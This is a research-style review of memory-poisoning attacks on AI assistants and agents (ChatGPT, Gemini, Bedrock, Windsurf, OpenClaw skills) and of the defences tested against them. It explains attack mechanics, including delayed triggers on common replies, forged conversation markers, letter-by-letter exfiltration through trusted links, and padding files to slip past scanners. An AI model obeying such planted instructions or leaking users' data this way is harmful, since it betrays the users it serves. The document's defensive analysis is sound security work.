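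Rehberger reported the complete SpAIware attack in June 2024. In July his attack text stopped working, but he found a variation that worked. OpenAI fixed the leak in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app. OpenAI had extended memory to free and paying users at the start of that month, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

The fix stopped the app from sending conversations out through images, though Rehberger noted that url_safe still let some information through. An attacker could still use a website or document to plant memories that gave the assistant false facts or made it refuse to answer.

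*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of attacks on agents, models SpAIware as a series of sessions that each begin by loading the memory as untrusted text. One possible fix is to block memory writes after an assistant has read something untrusted, and then to trust whatever is in memory. The analysis can't show whether this would work, because its model doesn't include how memory changes. The fix also wouldn't protect anyone whose memory an attacker had already poisoned, since the assistant would now trust the hostile entry.

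### Memories that the assistant saves later

Google's Gemini already had the kind of protection that Rehberger had looked for in ChatGPT. It generally did not use certain sensitive tools, which seemed to include the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger described a way around this protection in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* in February 2025.

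In one demonstration, a researcher uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add an instruction to the summary to save certain false facts if the user gave one of a few common replies. Gemini then offered to say more about Einstein. When the researcher answered, Gemini treated the answer as permission and saved the false facts, including that he was 102 years old. Both "yes" and "no" were triggers, so declining the offer would not have prevented the attack.

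An attentive user could have noticed the attack, because the conditional instruction was visible in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information. Only paying subscribers had the memory feature at that time. Google judged the attack unlikely and its impact low. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. Neither had measured how often people open such documents or overlook the notice.

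The technique isn't specific to Gemini. In the MPBench experiments, too, commands set to trigger on a likely user reply got into memory more often than direct commands to remember. Techzine reports that after Rehberger earlier used delayed commands to steal data from Gemini, Google restricted the links Gemini could display but took no further steps against delayed commands.

When an assistant writes to memory at the end of a session, a similar delay occurs without any reply from the user. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025). The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform companies use to make their own agents. The platform was in public use, but the assistant was the team's own. It used Amazon's standard prompts and Amazon's Nova Premier model.

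In the demonstration, the attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page containing invisible instructions. The assistant answers normally because the instructions are aimed at the model that will summarise the session. That model's input includes the page's text, where the attacker has placed forged markers for the end of one conversation and the start of another. The instructions are between these markers, so they appear to be outside the transcript, where the summariser's own instructions would be. The main attack in the sleeper-memory study later used a similar trick.

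The summariser recorded the attacker's instructions as a goal of the session. Amazon's standard prompt also included an instruction never to forget any detail, which may have made this more likely. Bedrock then loaded the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and sent the booking details to the attacker in a web request. Developers can keep such summaries for up to 365 days.

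Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on the policy against prompt attacks in Guardrails, its optional filter. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, and agreed that Guardrails and an optional check on user input can stop this attack. It did not report whether an attack redesigned to get past those protections would succeed, so the demonstration is good evidence about a minimally protected agent but little evidence about one with the filter on. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products that the report recommends as defences, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

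### Attacks on assistants that browse the web

By 2025, OpenAI had separated browsing from memory. When ChatGPT opened a web page, a second model, SearchGPT, read it without access to the user's memories. *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025 by the security company Tenable, describes seven ChatGPT weaknesses and attack techniques, several of which combine to get around this separation.

In one version, a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a blog post, and SearchGPT reads a hostile comment below it. SearchGPT has no access to memory, but the comment makes it add new instructions to its answer. ChatGPT then finds these instructions in its own side of the conversation and follows them, including one to save a memory. A display bug could hide the added text, because ChatGPT's website did not show anything after the first word on the opening line of a code block.

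In the memory demonstration, ChatGPT stored a supposed preference for leaking private information in every response. The data had to get past the url_safe check, which trusted addresses at bing.com. Links in Bing's search results begin with that address but redirect to other websites. Tenable could not change these links to carry a user's data, so it created a page for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT spell out the data by loading the pages' Bing links in order. A 30-letter secret would take 30 links, so the method is more practical for a name than for a whole conversation.

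Tenable showed that a user's ordinary question can expose ChatGPT to hostile instructions. It created websites about obscure subjects, including its own team, and showed the instructions only to OpenAI's browsing system. When a researcher asked ChatGPT about the team, it found the site and followed the instructions. Tenable noted that hundreds of millions of people use such assistants, but its test site faced little competition in the search results. An attacker who wanted to reach people asking a common question would have to compete with established websites.

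The user could also click a link that opened ChatGPT and automatically submitted a question. Microsoft has found companies using similar links to plant recommendations.

Tenable did most of this research on ChatGPT 4o and confirmed that several of the weaknesses still existed in ChatGPT 5. It demonstrated the phishing, blog-comment and search attacks on ChatGPT 5, but the memory attack only on ChatGPT 4o. OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of the weaknesses. Mitchell (2025), in *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns*, reports that others remained when Tenable published its findings.

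Attackers could also use browsing to read existing memories without planting new ones. In Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, hostile text made Gemini put saved details such as the user's name, job and location into a web address and open it. Google's protections against leaks through images and links did not apply to the browsing tool, and Gemini did not ask for confirmation. Tenable reported the problem on 16 April 2025, and Google has since blocked this route.

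A hostile email could work in much the same way. *Here comes the AI worm* had already shown, on a test system, the danger of assistants that store incoming messages. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Gemini in production. Instructions that the researchers hid in an email's subject line made the assistant open a browser and send out the topic of one of the user's emails. The researchers also described how a worm could use this route to steal contacts and email itself to them.

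### Coding agents, connected apps and shared accounts

Coding agents often read files written by strangers. Windsurf is a programming tool whose agent, Cascade, can create memories without the developer's approval. In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* (2025), Rehberger put hostile instructions in a comment in a source code file. When a developer asked Cascade to analyse the file, Cascade saved the instructions, and they remained available in later conversations. He combined this with the old image leak to send details of the conversation to his server. An attacker might also use a planted memory to instruct the agent to add security holes to the developer's code, though Rehberger raised this only as a possibility.

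Windsurf showed in a small area of the window that Cascade had saved something. Rehberger said he had sometimes missed such additions during ordinary use. This is only one expert's anecdote, but it is relevant to the threat models' assumption that nobody will notice a planted memory. Rehberger noted that two other agents, Devin and Manus, suggest memories to the user before saving them.

Attackers can also try to keep the assistant's reply from revealing the attack. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a laboratory study of personal agents, trains attack emails to do this. It scores each attempt on whether the agent stores the planted memory and whether its reply reveals the attack. The user makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of recent emails.

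Rehberger reported the Windsurf problem on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but then stopped answering, so he published a partly redacted account three months later. Windsurf then promised fixes but gave no date.

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes attacks on ChatGPT through connected apps such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. The researchers could take data from these apps and from the user's chat history and saved memories. They could also make ChatGPT keep sending them the user's conversations, and they demonstrated a way to spread the attack to other people.

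*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a repost of a press report, explains that ZombieAgent also stole data one letter at a time, which worked because OpenAI had not stopped ChatGPT from adding a single letter to a web address. OpenAI responded by blocking links that come from emails, unless they appear in a well-known public index or the user supplied them in the chat.

In April 2026, a second report by Unit 42 described an ordinary access control weakness in a toolkit that helps developers get started with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, another platform for running agents. The toolkit automatically created permissions that covered a company's whole Amazon account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* explains that any agent with these permissions could read and change the memory of every other agent in the account.

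An attacker would first have to take over one agent, but after that would not need to persuade a model to save anything or wait for a user to open a file. *AgentPoison* assumes this kind of direct access to memory, so a careless set-up could make that assumption realistic. Amazon replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system", which leaves its customers to replace them.

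### Which attacks still work

Developers change their products without saying what they changed, so readers can't tell from an old report whether an attack still works. The table gives the last known status of each attack.

| Attack | What the developer did | What remained possible or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| False memories in ChatGPT (2024) | Made attacks through browsing harder | Planting through documents still worked in 2026, with different attack text, in a check by Pulipaka and colleagues |
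| SpAIware (2024) | Closed the image route in the macOS app | Planting memories, and sending data out by other routes |
| Delayed memory in Gemini (2025) | Rated the risk low and left the decision to the product team | Rehberger promised to report any fix, and his post records none |
| Bedrock travel assistant (2025) | Recommended its existing filters | Agents without those filters may still be vulnerable |
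| Tenable's ChatGPT attacks (2025) | Fixed some of the weaknesses | Tenable did not show the memory attack on ChatGPT 5 |
| Windsurf (2025) | Promised fixes | Rehberger's post gives no date for them |
| ZombieAgent | Restricted links from emails | Whether hostile text in an email can still plant a memory |
| AgentCore permissions (2026) | Told customers not to use the default roles in production | Accounts that still use those roles |

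When developers made a change, it usually blocked a route by which data could leave. In 2024 OpenAI blocked the route that SpAIware used, but Tenable found another the next year, through Bing links that url_safe trusted. The restriction on email links also blocks such a route. These changes are worthwhile because they stop particular thefts without making memory less useful. But they don't protect users from a planted fact that only misleads them, because that attack sends no data out.

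Repeating a published attack is also a poor test of a fix. A researcher who had tried only Rehberger's original SpAIware text after it stopped working in July 2024 would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem. A better test would use several new attacks and count both failures and successes.

*Bad Memory* (2026), an evaluation of prompt injection against agents with persistent memory, found that attack success and how long the hostile text lasted varied substantially between systems, models and attacker goals. Rehberger's success with Gemini in 2025 is therefore a reason for users of other assistants to check their memory settings, but it can't be used to estimate their risk.

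## Attempts observed outside the laboratory

A demonstration can't show whether anyone other than a researcher attacks assistants' memories. The best evidence that some people try comes from marketing. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, published in February 2026, describes companies that tried to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and food. (The post's introduction says "over 50" prompts.)

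### How a pre-filled link works

Most major assistants accept a web address with a prompt written into it. A company can use this as follows:

1. It puts a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, or sends the link by email.
2. The link contains the assistant's address, a request to summarise the page, and a request to remember the company as an authority on some subject.
3. When a reader clicks, the assistant opens with the whole prompt already in the input box.
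4. The assistant summarises the page, as the reader expected, and may also save the claim about the company.

The request arrives as the user's own message rather than through indirect prompt injection, so training a model to distrust instructions in web pages would offer little protection. In the sleeper-memory study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each agreed to save more than half of the standing instructions that researchers directly asked them to remember. Those included instructions to leak data, so models might be even more likely to save a request to trust a recipe site, unless the developer treats text from links differently.

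A reader who holds the cursor over the button can see the prompt in the full address, and the prompt also appears in the input box after the click. But by then it may be too late to object. The Decoder's *Some “Summarize with AI” buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a Microsoft screenshot in which the assistant has already started its answer.

All the prompts Microsoft found included phrases meant to make their effect last, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". The most aggressive ones contained complete marketing copy, including product features, for the assistant to store. One prompt promoted a web address that was easy to confuse with a well-known site, and another came from a security vendor. All the senders were real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

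The claims these companies wanted stored were self-serving, but not necessarily false. Their method is objectionable mainly because a reader who clicks a button for a summary hasn't agreed to change what the assistant remembers. Search Engine Journal had made this criticism before Microsoft's report, noting that users get no notice that such a link will try to add something to their ChatGPT memory.

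### The tools behind the buttons

The method began as published marketing advice. In June 2025, *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) proposed buttons that send readers to an assistant, in response to falling traffic from Google. Yesilyurt called the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and gave sample links for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI Mode. He also suggested that online shops use the links before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already recognize the brand when customers asked what to buy.

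Yesilyurt said the method was working, but his evidence was screenshots of website traffic and a ChatGPT response. He didn't report how many people had clicked or how many assistants had stored anything. He also acknowledged that the links might not work properly in the free version of ChatGPT.

Website owners can get the prompts from ready-made tools. Microsoft traced the trend to tools such as a free CiteMET software package, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) also names a link generator, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, which is marketed as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory". LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* gives a code example that creates links for at least eight assistants at once. The example includes a request to remember the brand as an expert, so a developer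 who copies it adds that request to every button.

### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's figures are counts of attempts. The report doesn't say how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant stored the claim, or how often a stored claim changed a recommendation. It includes an example of a saved memory that names a website as a trusted source, but the researchers created the example and the website is fictional.

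Microsoft says that the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Their success therefore probably changed during the study, and a link that worked in December might have failed by February.

The report also omits the number of emails or links that the researchers reviewed, so readers cannot calculate what share were manipulative. The 50 prompts could be a small part of the total, because a review of email misses buttons on web pages that nobody emailed. Microsoft gives its customers search queries that look for manipulative links by words such as "remember" and "trusted". If the researchers used similar searches, they would have missed requests worded differently, and the finding that every prompt asked for a lasting effect would partly reflect how they searched.

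One of the published queries finds clicks on these links in organisations that use Microsoft's link protection, so Microsoft could have counted clicks for at least some customers, but the report doesn't include a count. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells the security product that runs the queries. This is a reason to be cautious about its statement that the technique is "already widespread", but not to doubt that the 50 prompts exist.

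Other accounts have overstated the findings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) said the method "worked against" Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and others, but Microsoft had reported only attempts against them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies", although Microsoft found 31 companies. It also classifies the case as an incident with realised harm because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. A researcher who counted such entries as cases of harm would include attempts that may not have misled anyone.

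Researchers at the security company Varonis found that a specially written link could make Microsoft Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent, according to another entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker could use such a link to take data from connected apps and plant lasting memories. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026. The entry's summary names no victims, but the flaw shows that an attacker could use links for more than advertising.

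### Use after the warning

Microsoft's warning did not end the practice. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, which includes data up to March 2026, reports that hundreds of bloggers were experimenting with such buttons, and that plugins from Feast, Hubbub and Shareaholic made them easy to add. Some buttons only offer a summary or help with a recipe. Others are openly labelled "Remember this site", which makes them closer to a bookmark than an attack. The article also defends a pre-filled prompt that asks the assistant to summarise a cod recipe and associate the blog with expertise in quick seafood dinners, because users can see the prompt and edit or ignore it. That defence would be reasonable if the assistant waits for the user to press enter, but weaker if the prompt runs immediately, as Microsoft describes.

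Readers of one popular food blog, Leite's Culinaria, clicked these buttons 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions but only 745 times for a summary, according to the article. The article doesn't specify whether those buttons also instructed the assistant to remember the site.

Visits from ChatGPT to the blog rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart. A planted memory could have contributed, but so could the growing use of ChatGPT or the written summaries that the blog added to its pages at the same time. The article compares the blog only with its own earlier traffic, and its author, a consultant to food bloggers, says there is no evidence that the buttons directly increase citations by AI systems at scale. Testing whether the buttons affect memory would require clicking them from fresh accounts and checking what each assistant had stored.

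### Hidden instructions on the open web

Other field studies have searched web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems. In one of the first large-scale studies, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches with a partly manual procedure and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400.

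Website operators had placed 81% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user contributions, the route Tenable used to attack ChatGPT through a blog. Many of the injections in the full collection were defensive, including some meant to stop AI systems from using a page or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Roughly 1,500 were attempts to manipulate reputation. On one website, 540 pages contained instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to cite it.

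The researchers also tested the injections on 13 models that had to summarise a page. The highest success rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates measure what the model did immediately. They don't show how often a page could plant a memory, because that can happen without any visible change to the summary. The search also relied on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and might miss a polite request to remember a website.

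Google carried out a similar search. Its researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* in April 2026, say that most of what they found looked like "experiments or pranks" by individual website authors. A few pages contained simple instructions for agents to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the search covered static websites such as blogs and forums but not social media. It also didn't cover private emails and documents, which many experiments on planted memories use to deliver the attack.

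*prompt injection*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Moody on the website Techdirt, includes an August 2026 case in which a litigant without a lawyer hid instructions to AI tools in court filings and added more after being caught. The case involves how an AI tool reads a document rather than what it stores in memory, but it shows that people outside security research and marketing have tried to influence AI systems with hidden instructions.

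### Hostile skills for agents

Attackers can also reach an agent's memory through a *skill*, a package of instructions, often with code, that users install to give the agent a new ability. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026) examined a skill for OpenClaw called devinism, which presents itself as "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. Its installer adds text to two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. The added text can remain after the user deletes the skill.

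Anyone could download the skill that VirusTotal describes, which changes an agent's persistent instructions. But the user has to run the installer, and the change doesn't depend on a model deciding to save anything. VirusTotal doesn't report how many people installed the skill.

*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public OpenClaw skills, judged 49 (1.9%) likely to be malicious. It names one, wake-up-skill, that poisons agent memory with attacker-controlled content. This appears to be the skill VirusTotal calls a "semantic worm", because the publisher is the same and the names nearly match. VirusTotal found that the skill makes the agent contact a server every four hours for new instructions and encourages it to recruit other agents, but thought it was probably an art project or social experiment. Together, the two reports therefore seem to describe two memory-changing skills, neither of which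 has a clear criminal purpose.

Criminals who publish skills often have faster ways to make money. *ClawdPwned* describes other skills that collected credit card details, passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker whose code is already running on someone's computer has little need to plant a memory in the assistant and wait for it to take effect.

Unit 42 found five more malicious skills between February and May 2026 that OpenClaw's marketplace had not blocked. One, money-radar, gives financial advice. Before answering a question, it downloads a list of about 60 products, and it has the agent use links that earn the publisher a commission. The installed skill gives the publisher the kind of lasting influence over recommendations that the 31 companies Microsoft identified sought through stored memory. The publisher can also change the products at any time without planting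 anything new.

In another of the five skills, the attacker put malicious instructions at the start of a file and added 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. VirusTotal's scanner returned a clean verdict. The attacker used length to avoid detection, but by a conventional file scanner rather than a guardrail model.

### Whether anyone has been harmed

As of November 2026, there appears to be no published, confirmed case in which a planted memory harmed a user. Confirming one would require evidence that someone else planted the memory, that it changed the assistant's advice or actions, and that the user suffered a loss as a result. Microsoft's report contains no case with evidence of all three. Its accounts of a failed business and a child exposed to an unsuitable game are hypothetical examples.

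David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (3 November) that security researchers are still the main people demonstrating memory poisoning and that attackers don't yet use it broadly. He gives no data, so this is one specialist's judgement. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Microsoft's description of a widespread practice, because Microsoft was describing marketing by legitimate companies rather than use by attackers.

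The lack of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for theft from bank accounts. A user whose assistant recommends a slightly worse invoicing service has no obvious loss to report and may have forgotten clicking a button weeks earlier. Even users who find the stored entry may not be able to tell where it came from. Assistant developers can look for such cases more easily because they could compare stored memories with the wording of known links.

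## Tests of defences and of repair

A defence can stop an assistant from storing a hostile memory, keep that memory out of later conversations, limit what the assistant does with it, or remove it afterwards. Almost all the measured results come from prototypes. The evidence from products is mostly that particular attacks stopped working. OpenAI blocked the image route attackers used to steal conversations, Anthropic took user memories out of Claude Code's system prompt, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. These reports don't give success rates before and after the change, so they don't show how much safer the products became.

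A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker rewords it. An adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns with knowledge of the defence, is a more demanding test. In *The attacker moves second* (2026), Nasr and others found that adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Few studies of memory defences have included adaptive attacks.

### Warnings and labels at the point of writing

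Pulipaka and colleagues did try one in their sleeper-memory study, for assistants that write their own memories. They tested four defences that change only the text the model receives:

- *Plain warning*: the system prompt tells the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- *Optimised warning*: an automatic method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites that warning to resist attacks that got past earlier versions.
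- *Marked text*: tags surround all outside content, and a strict reminder forbids memories from anything inside them.
- *Plain warning and marked text* together.

For the adaptive attack, the researchers reran their search for an attack template, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table gives injection rates for the 500 behaviour goals, such as planting a false preference. Each pair lists the rate for the original attack first.

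| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marked text | Plain warning and marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
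| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for the adaptive attack on DeepSeek.)

With the optimised warning, Kimi stored 31 of the 500 original memories but 323 of the adaptive ones, while Claude and Gemini stored none of either. A developer who tested only the original attack on GPT-5.5 would prefer the optimised warning to marked text (1.2% against 4.6%), but the adaptive attack reverses that order. No defence was best for every model. Marked text protected Kimi well but GPT-5.4 hardly at all. The main comparison doesn't include marked text combined with the optimised warning.

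In several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the original, which means the search had not found the strongest attack available. The zeros for Claude and Gemini therefore apply only to the two attack templates tested.

The plain and optimised warnings didn't stop the assistants from saving things when users directly asked them to. A strict rule could still get in the way of someone who wants an assistant to remember a booking number from an attached email. The researchers ran these tests in their reconstructions of the products, and their check on live websites covered the attack but none of the defences.

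### Detectors and plain false statements

Another option is to scan a document before the assistant reads it. In the same study, the best scanner, built on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the attack text so that it could be cut out. Simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity, using only 125 documents, also separated poisoned documents from clean ones well (an AUC above 0.95). Both scores measure detection, not the injection rate. The classifiers need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API couldn't use them.

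The attack text in that study contained a fake request from the user, which a scanner can look for. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on a wider mix of attacks. In the table, "visible" attacks use commands or repetition, while "disguised" attacks look like ordinary facts, task records or procedures.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Visible attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | False alarms on harmless text |
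|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge, did best overall, but even a 1% false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 documents were hostile, PromptArmor would catch about 68 and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its warnings would be correct.

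The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection of disguised attacks rose from 18.3% to 46.7%, while its false alarms rose to 5.3%. PromptArmor got slightly worse. CommandSans improved a lot, though not enough for use in a product. It caught more attacks after retraining (61.0%), and its false alarms fell from 45.0% to 8.7%. Given this improvement, the paper's conclusion that the weakness is structural may be too strong.

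Torres and colleagues found the same divide with their GhostWriter emails. DataFilter detected none of them. PromptArmor, run on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the emails that contained orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts. Lin and colleagues report a similar limit from Karunanidhi's 2026 paper *Utility under attack*, where plain false assertions got past the content screening it evaluated. A system can't tell from the text alone whether a sentence such as "Dana's new address is dana@example.com" is true. It needs to know who wrote the sentence or check it against something else.

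### Deciding which memories to keep and use

Torres and colleagues designed their defence, AM-Sentry, partly around who wrote each memory. Its saving policy controls what enters the store, and its retrieval screen checks memories again before they reach the assistant.

The saving policy comes in three levels. The loosest asks a model whether a memory would be useful. The middle level asks the model to score four things from 0 to 1: how trusted the origin is (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), what type of memory it is (*t*) and how useful it would be (*u*). Two formulas then decide:

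*Usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r*

*Vulnerability = t(1 − o)*

The system stores a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted outside email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email scores 0.8 for vulnerability and the system rejects it. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so a colleague's new address in the same email scores 0.08 for vulnerability. If the model rates the address as essential (*u* = 1) but wholly unreliable (*r* = 0), its usefulness is 0.6 and the system stores it. By this calculation, GhostWriter's own example, a false change of address, can pass the policy. A plain fact has a type score of zero, so it always passes the vulnerability test, whoever sent it.

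The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects any memory that scores badly for its potential to change the agent's behaviour, and also considers whether the memory contradicts others, can be verified or gives instructions. A second model then checks for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first. In the tests, the middle level let through at least 70% of the polite attack emails with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level reduced the average to 15% across those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Llama 3.1 8B applied the checklist poorly and admitted 77%.

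The retrieval screen drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain directives, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Without any defence, about 60% of the planted memories took effect. Combining the screen with the strictest policy reduced the average end-to-end attack success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

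The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. With the memory system A-Mem, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by at most about 0.04. But the researchers measured this on a simulated working week and chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They say they didn't test attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker could read the checklist and write an email that scores well on it.

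A-MemGuard, described by Lin and colleagues, retrieves several related memories, reasons from each one independently, and treats disagreement between the results as a sign that something is wrong. Suppose an agent that handles refunds retrieves five past cases. Four lead it to check the order before paying, and one leads it to pay immediately, so A-MemGuard treats that one as suspect. When it detects an attack, it saves a "lesson" from it for later use.

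This method suits agents that store records of how they solved tasks. Torres and colleagues object that it doesn't apply to stores of facts, because a saved email address contains no reasoning to compare. The method also seems to depend on genuine memories outnumbering planted ones. An attacker who planted several records that agreed with each other might make the genuine one look like the anomaly.

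RobustRAG, a defence for document collections, generates answers from retrieved passages in isolation and then combines the answers. For each query, it can guarantee a minimum quality of response as long as no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages are corrupt. A personal memory store often can't meet such a condition, since a user may have mentioned a fact only once.

Ranking memories by origin avoids the need for a majority. In an invented example, a search scores a true memory from the user at 0.70 and a false one from a web page at 0.80. Subtracting 0.15 from everything that came from outside puts the true memory first. But an accurate email from a supplier, originally at 0.78, also falls below the user's memory and may no longer reach the assistant, even if it is the only record of a changed delivery date. Karunanidhi measured this trade-off. Lin and colleagues report that,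 over the range of similarities he studied, stronger penalties could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence from untrusted sources.

Leaks are simpler to defend against when the problem is one user's memories reaching another. In a 2026 study with synthetic users, cited by Lin and colleagues, Mudgal and others found that any one of three measures could block such leaks: separate stores, a filter on ownership labels, or a check of ownership on the search results. The filter and the check work only if every derived memory keeps the correct ownership label, as the bug in *Entity-Collision* showed. The HEAMS evaluation found that a policy restricting what the assistant could recall reduced leaks, but also reduced how much permitted information the assistant shared.

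### Limiting what a memory can do

Even if some hostile memories will always get through, a system can restrict what they influence. CaMeL, FIDES and PCAS do this for agents in general. Lin and colleagues describe them as separating data from control, so that untrusted content may supply information for a task but has limited influence on which tools the agent uses and in what order. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and send the summary to her manager. The request fixes the steps, so text in the report can affect the summary but can't add a step that sends the file somewhere else.

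This approach doesn't need to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack does little to help it succeed. It has two gaps in protecting memory. It offers little protection against a false fact that slants a recommendation, because the attacker doesn't need the agent to do anything unusual. Lin and colleagues also note that defences of this kind largely operate within one session. If the system saves a sentence from the report and loads it next month without its "untrusted" label, the restriction no longer applies.

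Provenance schemes are designed to keep that label attached. Three of them have formal guarantees, each of which holds only if an implementation meets certain conditions.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs a record of where each memory came from and which memories the system derived from it. A gate checks these records before the agent takes a sensitive action. According to Lin and colleagues, distrust is guaranteed to pass from a memory to those derived from it only if the critical links between them stay above an attribution threshold. If a hostile web page shapes a summary but the system scores the page's contribution below the threshold, the guarantee doesn't cover that summary. An attacker would therefore want text that strongly influences what the system writes to memory but receives a low attribution score.

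Louck's TMA-NM (2026) addresses how a hostile claim can gain authority. A summariser can restate the claim as fact, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can manufacture several sources that seem to confirm it. Under Louck's rule, a memory's authority comes only from its authenticated origin and from explicit endorsement, so repetition doesn't increase it.

Louck checked the rule in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for software to examine the states they can reach. The check was bounded to systems of a limited size, and Louck supplemented it with an inductive-invariant argument, which shows that a property is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. Both the check and the argument depend on the implementation labelling and attributing origins correctly. They don't protect against software that records a stranger's email as the user's own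 words, which is the mistake the main sleeper-memory attack was designed to cause.

PerMIT, also from 2026, asks the user to confirm the exact value a tool will use, such as the address to which the email tool will send a file. A proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, covers the integrity of actions in the single-user core and the integrity of the agent's reasoning for a fixed transcript of what it displays. An extension that draws on endorsements from a wider community needs further assumptions about probabilities. Confirmation also relies partly on the user to notice that an address is wrong.

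A narrower proposal, *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), deals with memory entries that record a safety check as already done. Before skipping the check, the agent looks for a receipt written by the trusted software that carries out its actions. A forged approval like the one in *Compaction Laundering* would have no such receipt.

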